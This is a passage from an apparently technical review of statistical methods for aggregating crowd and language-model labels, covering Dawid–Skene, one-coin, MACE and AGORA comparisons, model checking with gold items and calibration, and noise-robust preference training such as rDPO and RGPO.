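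He and colleagues also removed bad workers while collecting labels. After each batch of 50 abstracts, one of the researchers labeled ten by hand and used the results, among other signs, to decide whose work to inspect. The filtered columns below exclude every worker they removed at any point, 82 of 216 on the basic interface and 70 of 199 on the advanced one.

| Method | Basic, all workers | Basic, filtered | Advanced, all workers | Advanced, filtered |
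|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 47.7% | 52.2% | 44.2% | 49.0% |
| Dawid–Skene | 54.9% | 60.4% | 55.5% | 63.7% |
| GLAD | 60.8% | 61.6% | 63.1% | 69.2% |
| MACE | 67.5% | 67.5% | 79.8% | 80.7% |
| One-coin | 66.3% | 67.1% | 51.7% | 81.5% |

The one-coin model and MACE lead in most columns, sometimes by a wide margin. He and colleagues attribute the one-coin model's success to its simplicity, which helps on a data set of modest size.

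The results for the rarest class support this. The reported recall figures imply that the expert put only 21 of the 3,177 segments in "other". An average worker on the advanced interface labeled 319 segments, so about two of them belonged to that class, far too few to estimate its row of the worker's confusion matrix. On the filtered labels, Dawid–Skene put about 185 segments in "other", ten of them correctly, while the one-coin model put six there, all correctly.

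Those false alarms explain less than a third of the 18-point gap between the two models. The "purpose" class accounts for more of it. Dawid–Skene and majority vote each assigned more than three times as many segments to that class as the expert did, while the one-coin model assigned about 1.2 times as many. The crowd evidently overused the label, and the Dawid–Skene algorithm usually starts from the crowd's votes. If those votes wrongly put many segments in "purpose", a full confusion matrix can fit the mistake, because each worker's row for that class can hold any set of probabilities. The one-coin model has to fit all five classes with a single accuracy per worker, which probably makes it harder for the model to fit a spurious class.

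However, the one-coin model did worse than Dawid–Skene when all the advanced-interface workers were included, getting only 51.7% of segments right. Dropping 70 workers raised its accuracy to 81.5%. Instead keeping those workers and adding GPT-4 as another labeler raised it to 87.3%, even though GPT-4 contributed one label per segment, compared with twenty from humans, and was right only 83.6% of the time by itself.

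Such jumps probably occur because the likelihood has two separate peaks, one where the careless workers look reliable and one where the careful workers do, and a small change in the data determines which peak EM reaches. Bias and variance can't explain jumps like these. Removing the 70 workers barely changed MACE's results. MACE may have been so stable because He and colleagues used the original program, which tries many random starting points and keeps the best fit.

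Adding GPT-4 to the filtered advanced labels gave the best results of the study, 87.5% with the one-coin model and 87.0% with MACE. The crowd was slightly better than GPT-4 at recognizing findings and worse at everything else, so combining the two could improve accuracy. The other methods failed to achieve this. Dawid–Skene with GPT-4 reached 78.2%, which is lower than GPT-4 alone. On the basic interface, no method improved on GPT-4 alone.

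He et al. could identify the best combination only because they had expert labels for every segment. They also used a 2023 model on one task. But Liu and Hou (2026) reported a similar result in *Aggregating Crowd of LLMs for Cost-Effective Data Annotation*, where combining small language models with crowd workers produced better labels than either group alone.

### Changing the number of items

None of these studies isolates the effect of having few labels per worker, since the crowds and the tasks differ too. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) comes closer by keeping the workers fixed and changing the number of items. The workers are five language models that rate texts on short scales. SummEval has 1,600 news summaries, Topical-Chat has 360 replies from conversations, and WMT22 has 19,725 passages translated from English into German. Ahn fitted every method to the full sets and to 50 random samples of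 50 items each, then used rank correlation to measure how well each method's ranking of the items matched human ratings. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Method | SummEval, all | Topical-Chat, all | WMT22, all | SummEval, 50 | Topical-Chat, 50 | WMT22, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 0.521 | 0.672 | 0.416 | 0.526 | 0.668 | 0.402 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.555 | 0.695 | 0.423 | 0.529 | 0.678 | 0.399 |
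| GLAD | 0.545 | 0.685 | 0.419 | 0.543 | 0.680 | 0.405 |
| MACE | 0.533 | 0.690 | 0.418 | 0.546 | 0.682 | 0.404 |
| AGORA | 0.556 | 0.705 | 0.426 | 0.550 | 0.696 | 0.409 |

Dawid–Skene beats GLAD and MACE on all three full datasets but loses to both on all three with 50 items, although the difference on Topical-Chat is tiny. The calculation predicts this reversal. On a five-point scale, each judge's confusion matrix has 25 cells, so 50 ratings average two per cell. On SummEval, 25% of the cells have fewer than five observations with all 1,600 summaries, compared with 86% with 50.

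Dawid–Skene's lead over the plain average shrinks from 0.034 to 0.003 on SummEval but only from 0.023 to 0.010 on Topical-Chat. Most of the Topical-Chat scales have two or three points, so a judge's matrix has two or six free numbers instead of 20. The full Topical-Chat set is also much smaller, so there is less data to lose.

AGORA, Ahn's own method, is a compromise between one number and a full matrix that works only for ordered ratings. It gives each item a hidden quality θ, and each judge a sensitivity α and a threshold β for every step up the scale. The probability that a judge gives a rating of at least k is

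1 / (1 + e^(−(αθ − β_k))).

Take a judge with a sensitivity of 2 and thresholds of −3, −1, 1 and 3 on a five-point scale. The judge's ratings of an average item (θ = 0) and of one that is a standard deviation better (θ = 1) would be:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average item | 5% | 22% | 46% | 22% | 5% |
| Better item | 1% | 4% | 22% | 46% | 27% |

The model therefore places most mistakes on neighboring ratings without estimating each cell of a confusion matrix. A harsh judge has higher thresholds, and a judge with a sensitivity of zero is a spammer. This takes five numbers per judge instead of 20. Ahn fits them by EM, with a prior that pulls the sensitivity of uninformative judges toward zero and changes the others little. An item's estimate is its expected quality given all its ratings, converted back to the rating scale.

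AGORA has the best score in every column, but only partly because it allows for judges' different sensitivities. Ahn also tried giving all the judges the same sensitivity when combining their ratings. With 50 items, this kept more than half of AGORA's advantage over the plain average on both SummEval and Topical-Chat. Much of the benefit at that size probably comes from correcting for harsh and lenient judges.

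The five judges also suit a method that weights them, because Ahn deliberately chose one strong judge and four much weaker ones. When Ahn drew 30 panels of five at random from 14 models, AGORA with 50 items beat the plain average by only 0.008 on SummEval and 0.003 on Topical-Chat, and tied with it on WMT22. Its gain was larger on panels whose members agreed with one another unevenly, as expected from the theory of weighted voting. Ahn points out that Paun and colleagues also found little difference between models when the annotators were about equally reliable.

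The random panels also show roughly how many items Dawid–Skene needs to be worth using. With 50 items it was worse than the plain average on all three benchmarks. With 100 it was very slightly ahead on SummEval and Topical-Chat but behind on WMT22, and with 200 it was ahead on those two and almost level on WMT22. Dawid–Skene might have done a little better with a different set-up, since Ahn stopped it after ten rounds of EM and it treats a rating of 4 as no closer to 5 than to 1.

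Judges who rate at random make Dawid–Skene's estimates worse, even though a confusion matrix can in principle describe such a judge perfectly, and the judge's ratings should then have no influence. Ahn added as many as eight random judges to panels of five or seven. With 50 items from SummEval, the plain average fell from 0.536 to 0.436 and Dawid–Skene from 0.533 to 0.469, while AGORA never fell below 0.543. Dawid–Skene is affected because, with two ratings per cell, a random judge's matrix shows some patterns by chance, and the model treats them as real.

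### Where the predictions hold and where they fail

The table compares these results with the break-even calculations. For the entity links, the two-class rule gives the gap between a worker's two accuracies above which a second number should help. The abstracts and summaries are compared with the two five-class examples, which break even at about 560 labels when errors have little pattern and 49 when they fall on neighboring grades.

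| Label set | Labels per worker | What the calculation favors | What did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity links, US | 165 | Full matrix if the gap exceeds 8 points | One coin |
| Entity links, India | 448 | Full matrix if the gap exceeds 5 points | One coin |
| Abstracts, basic interface, all workers | 294 | One coin, unless errors are strongly patterned | One coin |
| Abstracts, advanced interface, all workers | 319 | One coin, unless errors are strongly patterned | Full matrix |
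| News summaries, sample | 50 | Neither | GLAD and MACE |
| News summaries, full set | 1,600 | Full matrix | Full matrix |

The news summaries fit well. Five judges of mixed quality are a poor substitute for known true labels, so it makes sense that the full confusion-matrix model still does worse at 50 items. The sparse samples of entity links and the trouble with "other" in the abstracts also fit.

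The result on the full set of Indian entity links does not fit the pattern. The one-coin model did best there, but it should do so only if most workers were almost equally good at recognizing relevant and irrelevant links, which would be surprising. A shortage of labels can't explain the result either, because the Indian workers gave almost three times as many labels each as the US workers, yet the one-coin model's lead over BCC was slightly larger in India. Perhaps some links misled many workers at once, and the full matrices had more freedom to fit those shared mistakes. Or perhaps the evaluation is faulty, given what it reports for majority vote. Until someone recomputes the figures, they are weak evidence for the one-coin model.

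The abstracts from the advanced interface are a different kind of exception. On these, the one-coin model did worse than Dawid–Skene with all workers included but much better after filtering. This reversal has little to do with how many parameters the labels can support. The calculation assumes that both models have reached roughly the right solution, which is the harder part with a crowd this careless.

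The calculation also leaves out correlated errors, which seem to matter more in the broad benchmarks than the choice between a confusion matrix and a single reliability per worker. On the 22 label sets, Dawid–Skene and the single-reliability BWA differ by 0.3 points on average, while EBCC, which models these correlations, is about a point above Dawid–Skene. EBCC has more parameters per worker than either, so ranking the methods by parameter count alone would have put it last on sparse data.

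## Choosing a model and checking it on one's own data

Because the best model differs so much between label sets, it makes sense to fit several models to one's own labels and check each of them. A workable order is:

1. Store every label with the identity of the worker who gave it, and count the labels per worker, per item and per class.
2. Ask an expert to label a random sample of items, and keep these gold items out of the fitting.
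3. Fit majority vote, the one-coin model, a confusion-matrix model with a prior, and the full matrix without one.
4. List the items on which they disagree, and read some of them.
5. Compare the models' accuracy on the gold items.
6. Check how well each model predicts held-out labels and reproduces the pattern of votes, whether workers' labels stay correlated, and whether the answer depends on the starting point.
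7. Check the probabilities, and correct them if they are too high or too low.

If the models disagree on hardly any items and only the labels matter, one can stop at step 4 and use majority vote.

Without worker identities, one can use only majority vote or a single confusion matrix for the whole crowd. Lefort and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the individual anonymous answers along with a data set's final labels.

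The count of labels per worker should include the median as well as the average. In the *Phrase Detectives* data that Paun and colleagues used, players gave 147 labels on average, but half gave 13 or fewer and the busiest gave 3,395. On the 800 sentence pairs, the average is 49 and the median is 20. When labels are spread this unevenly across workers, a confusion matrix with a prior is a sensible first choice.

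The disputed items often show what went wrong. If most of them belong to one class, the fitted share of that class may be wrong. If they all depend on one worker, the model may have given that worker an extreme weight based on a few labels. If an expert can't decide either, the items may not have a true label.

### How many gold items

On 100 gold items, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of 3.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 78% to 92%. This is far too wide to distinguish an 85% accurate model from an 88% accurate one. Detecting that difference four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 2,000 gold items per model if each model is tested on a separate sample.

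Testing both models on the same items takes fewer, because only items that exactly one model gets right affect the difference. If d is the share of such items and δ the difference in accuracy, the required number is roughly 7.85 × d/δ². With two classes, these are simply the items on which the models disagree, so the expert can skip the rest:

| Items on which the models disagree | Random gold items needed | Expert labels needed if the expert sees only disputed items |
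|---|---|---|
| 5% | 430 | 20 |
| 10% | 870 | 85 |
| 20% | 1,740 | 350 |

When the models disagree on 5% of items, the better one must be right on 80% of those, which is easy to see in a small sample of them. Disputed items show which model is better but not how accurate either one is, so measuring accuracy still requires a random sample. A random sample of 400 contains only about eight items from a class with a 2% share, so anyone who cares about a rare class should sample extra items that look like it.

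Experts make mistakes too. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study, found that wrongly assuming conditional independence biases the estimates, but much less than treating an imperfect test as a gold standard. If the expert is clearly fallible, it may be better to add the expert to the model as another worker.

### Predicting held-out labels

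A model can also be scored without gold items, on how well it predicts labels that the fit didn't use. Paun and colleagues split each worker's labels at random into five parts, fit the model to four, and predict the fifth. They split within workers because a model with a separate matrix for each person can't predict the labels of someone missing from the fit. The probability that worker w gives item i the label l is

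Σ_k T_ik π_w(k, l),

where the class probabilities and the matrix both come from the remaining labels. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labels the workers really gave.

In *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) compare seven two-class models by how well they predict each label when it is left out, using an approximation that needs only one fit per model. They tested the models on five dentists' readings of X-rays and on sentence pairs labeled by Mechanical Turk workers. On both datasets, models with a separate accuracy for each class predicted labels better than models with a single accuracy. The best model also gave each item a difficulty and a measure of how sharply the item separates good workers from bad ones.

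However, better predictions don't guarantee better labels. Mirror-image solutions make identical predictions but give opposite labels. Shared errors are worse, because they can make the wrong model score higher. In the earlier example, one worker is 90% accurate and two 60% workers share one set of answers. A model that treats the shared answers as the truth gives the workers' held-out labels an average probability of 80% (the geometric mean, which corresponds to the log score). A model with everyone's real accuracies gives them only 51%, because it treats the copiers' errors as independent. Yet the first model labels 60% of the items correctly, compared with 90% for the second. The first scores higher because the score measures how well a model predicts the workers' answers, and workers can agree for reasons unrelated to the truth.

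### Simulating labels from the fitted model

A posterior predictive check tests whether a model could have produced the data. One draws parameter values from the fitted distribution, simulates a new label wherever a worker gave a real one, and repeats both steps many times. One then chooses a summary, such as the number of items with a unanimous vote, and calculates the share of simulated datasets in which it is at least as large as in the real data. A share near 0.5 indicates a good fit on that summary, while a share near 0 or 1 means the model does not reproduce it well.

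Han and colleagues checked the number of positive votes per item. On both the X-rays and the sentence pairs, the Dawid–Skene model produced too many items with middling counts. Misleading items can cause this mismatch. Suppose again that workers are right 95% of the time on four fifths of the items in a class and 20% of the time on the rest, for an average of 80%. If five independent workers were each 80% accurate on every item, 26% of the items would split three to two. With the varying accuracies, only 7% would, because workers tend to be right or wrong together. If a model fails this check, a model with item difficulty or subtypes is worth trying.

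A fitted confusion matrix will nearly always reproduce how often each worker uses each label, so checking that summary reveals little. Summaries that involve several workers at once are more useful.

### Leftover correlation between workers

Two good workers' labels are correlated because both usually match the truth. The residual correlation for each pair of workers is their observed correlation minus the correlation implied by the fitted model. If errors are conditionally independent, the residuals should be close to zero.

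This check can detect a problem but is bad at locating it. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 data sets with four medical tests. Only tests 1 and 2 had related errors, and only on sick patients. The residuals indicated some misfit in 74.3% of the fitted models, but they flagged tests 1 and 2 12.1% of the time and the independent tests 3 and 4 64.9% of the time. The fitted model's estimate of the share of sick patients that tests 1 and 2 detect was typically about nine percentage points too high, and in some cases 40 points too high.

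The copier example shows why residual correlation can appear between the wrong two workers. If a fourth worker is added who is also 90% accurate, the one-coin fit still treats the copiers' answers as the truth, so it explains their perfect agreement exactly and leaves no residual between them. But it estimates that the two good workers are 58% accurate, which implies that they agree on 51% of items. They actually agree on 82%, so the residual correlation is between them. With only three workers there would be no residual, because three accuracies can match three agreement rates exactly.

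A large residual is therefore a reason to ask which workers could have shared a source, such as colleagues in one office or language models from one company, rather than to drop the pair with the largest value. When nobody knows which pairs are dependent, one option is to add a term for every pair, with a prior that shrinks unnecessary terms toward zero. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach in simulations.

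### Starting points

The stability check for EM compares fits that start from vote shares, from hard majority votes and from a few dozen random points. The one-coin model needs this check too, because a second peak in the likelihood may be why it scored only 51.7% on the sentences from medical abstracts.

For samplers, the usual statistic is R̂, which compares the variation between separate runs with the variation within each run. It is close to 1 when all the runs explore the same solution. Han and colleagues ran four chains per model and required R̂ below 1.01, while Paun and colleagues accepted values below 1.1. Han and colleagues also ruled out mirror-image solutions by forcing each worker's two accuracies to sum to more than 100%. This makes the runs agree, but the model can then describe a worse-than-chance worker only as a near-spammer.

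### Tuning settings without gold items

Many methods have adjustable settings, such as the strength of a prior or the number of communities. Choosing the settings that best predict the crowd's own labels often works fairly well in practice, although the example of the copiers shows that it can go wrong. Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025), in *crowd-hpo*, tested this approach on 13 ways of training a neural network from crowd labels, using 35 data sets that were all variants of five label collections. Choosing settings by their fit to noisy labels usually beat the default settings and came fairly close to choosing them with true labels.

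Without correct labels, nobody can tell when the chosen settings have failed. In the hardest dataset, 700 songs with one label each, 87% of the labels were wrong. For one method, choosing settings by agreement with the plain majority labels gave a 78.5% error rate. Weighting the labels by the workers' estimated reliability led to settings with an 89.1% error rate, worse than the defaults' 81.3%. The best criterion varied between methods, and the choice of criterion also changed which method performed best. Herde and colleagues suggest ranking the candidate settings by several criteria and taking the one with the best average rank. They studied classifiers rather than label aggregation alone, but the problem is the same. Even a small gold set would reveal a failure this large.

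### Checking and correcting the probabilities

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that 80% of the labels with a probability of 80% are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far it is from this. One sorts the gold items into bins by the probability of the chosen label, finds the gap in each bin between the average probability and the share of correct labels, and averages the gaps:

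ECE = Σ_m (n_m/n) |accuracy_m − probability_m|

Here n_m is the number of items in bin m, and n is the total number of items. Suppose one bin has 60 items with an average probability of 95%, of which 85% are right, and another has 40 items with an average of 70%, of which 65% are right. The ECE is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points.

Singer and colleagues, who found majority vote underconfident and Dawid–Skene overconfident on 39 sets of human labels, found GLAD and CrowdFM overconfident too. For majority vote, they took the winner's vote share as its probability. The average ECEs, in percentage points, are:

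| Method | All 39 sets | After scaling | Six large sets with many labels per item | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 12.0 | 10.6 | 12.3 | 4.5 |
| Dawid–Skene | 13.6 | 5.9 | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| GLAD | 13.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| CrowdFM | 12.5 | 4.3 | 5.1 | 1.5 |

The ECE is too high on small samples, as Lefort and colleagues point out. Even a perfectly calibrated model whose labels are right 80% of the time would have an ECE of about ten points with ten items in each bin, and about three points with 100. This bias doesn't explain most of the error in the table, because the averages for the 21 sets with at least 1,000 items are all still about 12 points.

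The correction in the table is temperature scaling, which raises every class probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1:

p_k^(1/T) / Σ_l p_l^(1/T)

Temperature scaling uses a single number T, the temperature, chosen to maximize the probability of the correct labels on a separate set of gold items. A T above 1 makes the model less confident. For example, T = 2 turns 98% into 87.5% in a two-class task. A T below 1 makes it more confident, so T = 0.5 turns the 67% from a two-to-one vote into 80%, which is the correct probability for three workers who are each 80% accurate. Scaling never changes which class is most probable, so it corrects the probabilities but not the labels.

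Temperature scaling cannot change a probability of exactly 0 or 1. A unanimous vote stays at 100% whether it comes from three workers or thirty, which is probably one reason why scaling helps majority vote so little. Zeros in the confusion matrices of a Dawid–Skene fit cause the same problem, and fitting the temperature T fails if even one gold item's true class has probability zero. A prior on the matrices prevents these zeros.

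Scaling can also make calibration worse. It raised majority vote's ECE from 2.0 to 11.9 points when Singer and colleagues replaced the crowd for the 800 sentence pairs with eleven language models. T is chosen to maximize the probability of the correct labels, not to minimize the ECE, so a few confident mistakes may have led to a T that made all the other probabilities too low. One should therefore measure the ECE again on gold items not used to choose T.

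### Software

Crowd-Kit, a Python library from Toloka, includes majority vote, Dawid–Skene, the one-coin model, GLAD and MACE. By default, its one-coin model stops after 100 rounds of EM, or earlier if the loss changes by less than 0.00001. It returns the labels, the class probabilities, each worker's accuracy and the loss after every round. If the loss is still changing at round 100, the limit is too low.

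*Peerannot*, also for Python, offers majority vote, vote shares, Dawid–Skene, a version that groups similar workers, and GLAD. Its Dawid–Skene model starts from the majority vote and has no prior. *Peerannot* can also simulate crowds, which is a good way to test models on labels shaped like one's own. In one simulation, 30 workers with strong random habits each gave about 67 labels on 200 items with five classes. Dawid–Skene labeled 89% of the items correctly and majority vote 77.5%. But on the real LabelMe pictures, which had at most three labels each, a classifier trained on Dawid–Skene labels was right on 81.1% of test pictures, compared with 85.6% for majority vote and 87.5% for GLAD.

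*Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020) presents the R package rater, which can fit a confusion-matrix model with a prior. Its default prior adds eight imaginary labels to each row of a worker's matrix, 60% of them correct, and three imaginary items to each class. The package also has functions for leave-one-out prediction and for simulating labels from the fitted model.

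When items have very few labels, a classifier trained on the items can supply extra evidence. Cleanlab's *Improve Consensus Labels for Multiannotator Data* describes a tool that combines such a classifier with the workers' labels. In Cleanlab's demonstration on simulated data, the tool was 97.6% accurate, compared with 90.5% for majority vote.

### Forty-five patients, from counts to a decision

The 1979 dataset of anesthetists' ratings is small enough to work through the whole procedure. Four of the doctors gave 45 ratings each and the first gave 135. Majority vote puts six patients in grade 3 and one in grade 4, so most doctors' confusion-matrix rows for those grades depend on one to six ratings. The dataset has no gold items.

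The fits agree on the grades of 41 patients. The table shows the other four and patient 3, whose probability varies widely. The column for the matrix with a prior comes from Pullin and colleagues, and the other columns can be computed from the ratings with the methods described earlier.

| Patient | Seven ratings | Majority | One coin | Matrix with prior | Full matrix, from vote shares | Full matrix, from majority |
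|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3, 3, 3, 4, 3, 3, 4 | 3 | 3 (100%) | 3 (97%) | 4 (100%) | 3 (100%) |
| 3 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 (85%) | 2 (61%) | 2 (100%) | 2 (100%) |
| 12 | 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 3 | 2 or 3 | 2 (97%) | 2 (87%) | 3 (100%) | 2 (100%) |
| 36 | 4, 3, 3, 4, 3, 4, 3 | 3 | 3 (99%) | 3 (78%) | 4 (100%) | 3 (100%) |
| 38 | 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 (59%) | 2 (71%) | 3 (98%) | 2 (100%) |

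The full matrix fails the stability check badly. Its two starting points give different grades to all four disputed patients, each time with near certainty. (The majority start breaks patient 12's tie in favor of grade 2.)

The one-coin model fails a simulation check. Under this model, errors fall evenly on the wrong grades, so about 21 of the 52 ratings that differ from the majority grade should be two or more grades away from it. Only one is that far away, the 4 that anesthetist 4 gave to patient 12.

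The confusion matrix with rater's default prior has the same fault to a lesser degree. The prior also spreads its imaginary mistakes evenly over the wrong grades, and there are so few real ratings that these mistakes still affect the estimates. A simulated data set would therefore contain about 16 distant errors.

If the first anesthetist tended to repeat mistakes, the three readings of each form would all match more often than the one-coin model predicts, because the model assumes independent errors. They match for 32 of the 45 patients, and the model predicts 31, so this check shows little sign of dependence. The evidence is weak, though, because the model also uses those three readings to estimate the correct grades.

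It is reasonable to keep the matrix model but change its prior so that nearly all the imaginary mistakes fall on neighboring grades. The rater package accepts a custom prior. Patient 12's grade is the most likely to change in the new fit, since a rating of 4 would then be much stronger evidence against grade 2. Another anesthetist should rate the five patients in the table, because the existing ratings leave their grades uncertain. The other 40 patients can keep their grades.

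## Preference labels used to train AI systems

The anesthetists' grades are useful in themselves, but many labels are collected only to produce something else. Developers of language models pay people to read a prompt and two responses and pick the better one. They then train the model on those choices, so a wrong label matters only through its effect on the trained model. Each comparison is an item with two classes, "first is better" and "second is better".

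### From a choice to a training signal

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) survey in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It begins by turning the choices into scores. A reward model gives each response a score r, and the Bradley–Terry model links the scores to the choices:

P(first preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

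If the first response scores 2.2 points higher, people should choose it 90% of the time. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change this probability, so only the difference between them matters. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, and developers fit it by maximizing the probability of the observed choices. They then train the language model that writes the responses to produce high-scoring ones, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior.

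Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Under that penalty, the best possible language model satisfies an equation that expresses the difference in reward through the model's own probabilities:

d = τ [ log π(y₁)/π₀(y₁) − log π(y₂)/π₀(y₂) ]

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y, π₀(y) is the probability it gave at the start, and τ is the strength of the penalty. DPO replaces r₁ − r₂ with d and minimizes −log σ(d) for each comparison in which the annotator chose y₁. Every choice therefore makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

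### One label per comparison

Very few public preference data sets have several labels for each comparison, as Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. With a single label per comparison, majority vote returns that label, and the Dawid–Skene model cannot estimate how reliable each annotator is. No two annotators share an item, so there are no agreement rates, and the likelihood depends only on how often each annotator gives each answer.

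The reward model can partly stand in for the missing annotators, because it pools similar comparisons. Suppose it predicts that 90% of people would choose the first response, and annotators report the opposite of their real choice 20% of the time. If the label is "second", the probability that it is such a mistake is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69.

This is the Bayes' rule step of the Dawid–Skene algorithm, with a prediction in place of other people's votes. It can also estimate each annotator's accuracy along with the rewards, as the 2013 model Crowd-BT does.

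Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a limit on how well reversed labels can be detected from differences in reward. Even if we knew the true difference in reward d exactly, and half of all labels were reversed, the best guess about whether a single label was reversed would be wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 10% for a pair on which 90% of people would agree. Their guarantee of finding every reversed label among n comparisons requires |d| to be slightly above log n for every comparison. With 20,000 comparisons, at least 99.995% of people would have to agree on each pair.

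### Why one accuracy per annotator suits comparisons

If a program randomizes the order of the two responses, "first" and "second" are arbitrary names. Swapping the responses moves an item from one class to the other, so the classes are equally common on average. An annotator who ignores position must also be equally accurate on both classes. The one-coin model's assumption that accuracy is the same in both rows of the confusion matrix therefore holds here, although it often fails for people who label pictures or diseases.

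The one-coin model is no longer correct if an annotator favors the response shown in a particular position. Like the earlier worker with accuracies of 60% and 90%, this annotator needs two accuracies, one for each position of the better response. This bias can be detected only if the data set records the order in which the responses appeared on the screen. Randomizing the order at least makes the bias help and hurt each response equally often, so it adds noise to the rewards without favoring one kind of response.

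Allowing ties adds a third class, and a full confusion matrix then has six free numbers. Symmetry reduces these to three for an annotator who ignores position:

- the probability of choosing the better response when there is one
- the probability of calling such a pair a tie
- the probability of recognizing a real tie

A one-coin model uses the same accuracy for all three classes, but people may be good at spotting the better response and reluctant to declare a tie. The three-number model seems a natural compromise, and it needs far fewer labels than the full matrix when ties are rare.

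A confusion matrix, whether symmetric or full, does not help with an annotator who prefers long answers, because that error depends on the responses themselves. The longer response may be in either position and may or may not be better.

### Random flips and robust losses

The simplest noise model reverses each choice with probability ε. If a fraction p of people really prefer the first response, the labels show

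(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

With a flip rate of ε = 0.2, a true preference of p = 0.9 appears as 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74, and the estimated difference in reward falls from 2.20 to 1.05. Most labels still favor the better response, so the ranking would stay the same with unlimited data. If we know ε, we can recover p by subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.6, but the division also magnifies the sampling error. Estimating p = 0.9 with the same precision therefore takes about six times as many labels as it would without flips.

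Robust DPO (rDPO) applies the same correction to the training loss. Write L for the DPO loss on the reported choice and L′ for the loss on the opposite choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss as

[(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε).

Robust DPO corrects for preference labels that are flipped with probability ε by using the loss [(1 − ε)L − εL′]/(1 − 2ε), where L is the DPO loss for the recorded label and L′ is the loss for the opposite label. At ε = 0.2 this is 1.33L − 0.33L′. Averaged over random flips, the terms for the wrong label cancel and the coefficients for the correct label add up to [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε) = 1, which leaves the loss that clean labels would have given. The formula reduces to ordinary DPO at ε = 0 and is undefined at ε = 0.5, where the labels are pure noise. Conservative DPO (cDPO) uses the simpler mixture (1 − ε)L + εL′, which keeps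 the model from becoming too sure of any label.

Both losses assume the same flip rate, ε, for every annotator, so they amount to a one-coin model in which all annotators have accuracy 1 − ε. Careful annotators therefore can't be given more influence than careless ones.

Luo and colleagues tested the methods on 19,852 comparisons, reversing up to 30% of the labels at random. They trained a small language model with each method and measured how often a separate reward model scored its answers higher than those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels. The table shows these win rates in percent, with the share of reversed labels increasing across the first four columns of results.

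| Method | None | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Even with the true flip rate supplied, rDPO recovered only part of the lost performance, and cDPO did worse than no correction. *PLC-DPO* (2026) and Luo and colleagues' RW-DPO treat each comparison separately. PLC-DPO estimates whether a pair is clean, flipped or tied, and in its own tests it beat the alternatives at every flip rate from 5% to 30%. RW-DPO leaves a label alone unless the model's prediction clearly contradicts it.

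PLC-DPO and RW-DPO both seem to be poor at finding flipped labels. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance would predict. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flips, along with 11–13% of the correct labels. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels had been flipped, so much of their lead must come from something other than finding flips.

Real errors are also unlikely to be random. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) describes an experiment that reversed labels based on response length to make shorter answers look better. Once the flip rate reached 20%, Dr. DPO, another loss designed for noisy labels, did worse than plain DPO. Random flips shrink every preference towards 50%, but length-based flips train the model on a false rule and can't be described by a single value of ε.

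### Rationality: errors on close calls

Another one-number model makes an annotator's mistakes depend on how close the responses are. It multiplies the difference in reward by a rationality parameter β:

P(first preferred) = σ(β(r₁ − r₂)).

This is the competence in Shejole and colleagues' model, and β = 1 gives the Bradley–Terry model exactly. A low β looks similar to a flip rate on moderately clear pairs but very different on obvious ones:

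| True preference | Observed with 20% flips | Observed with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 55% |
| 75% | 65% | 63% |
| 90% | 74% | 75% |
| 99% | 79% | 91% |
| 99.9% | 80% | 97% |

A flip rate describes an annotator who sometimes doesn't read the responses, while a low β describes one who reads them but can't see small differences. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses the second idea to simulate mistakes in judging which of two preferences is stronger, and calls it more realistic than uniform flips. An annotator's labels on obvious pairs are the best evidence of which model fits them.

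Liu and colleagues note in their survey that using a single β means assuming an annotator is equally reliable on every kind of prompt. A programmer may judge code well but medical advice badly. Some newer models let β vary with the topic or the annotator's background, while others give each person or group a separate reward function. Like a full confusion matrix, these extensions are limited by the small number of labels per annotator.

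### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

Huang and colleagues bring the Dawid–Skene model directly into this kind of training. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), dates from July 2026 and needs comparisons with several labels each. It works in three steps:

1. Fit a three-class confusion matrix for every annotator by EM, with the classes "A is better", "tie" and "B is better".
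2. Give each comparison its most probable class, and drop the ties.
3. Train on the rest, giving more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree.

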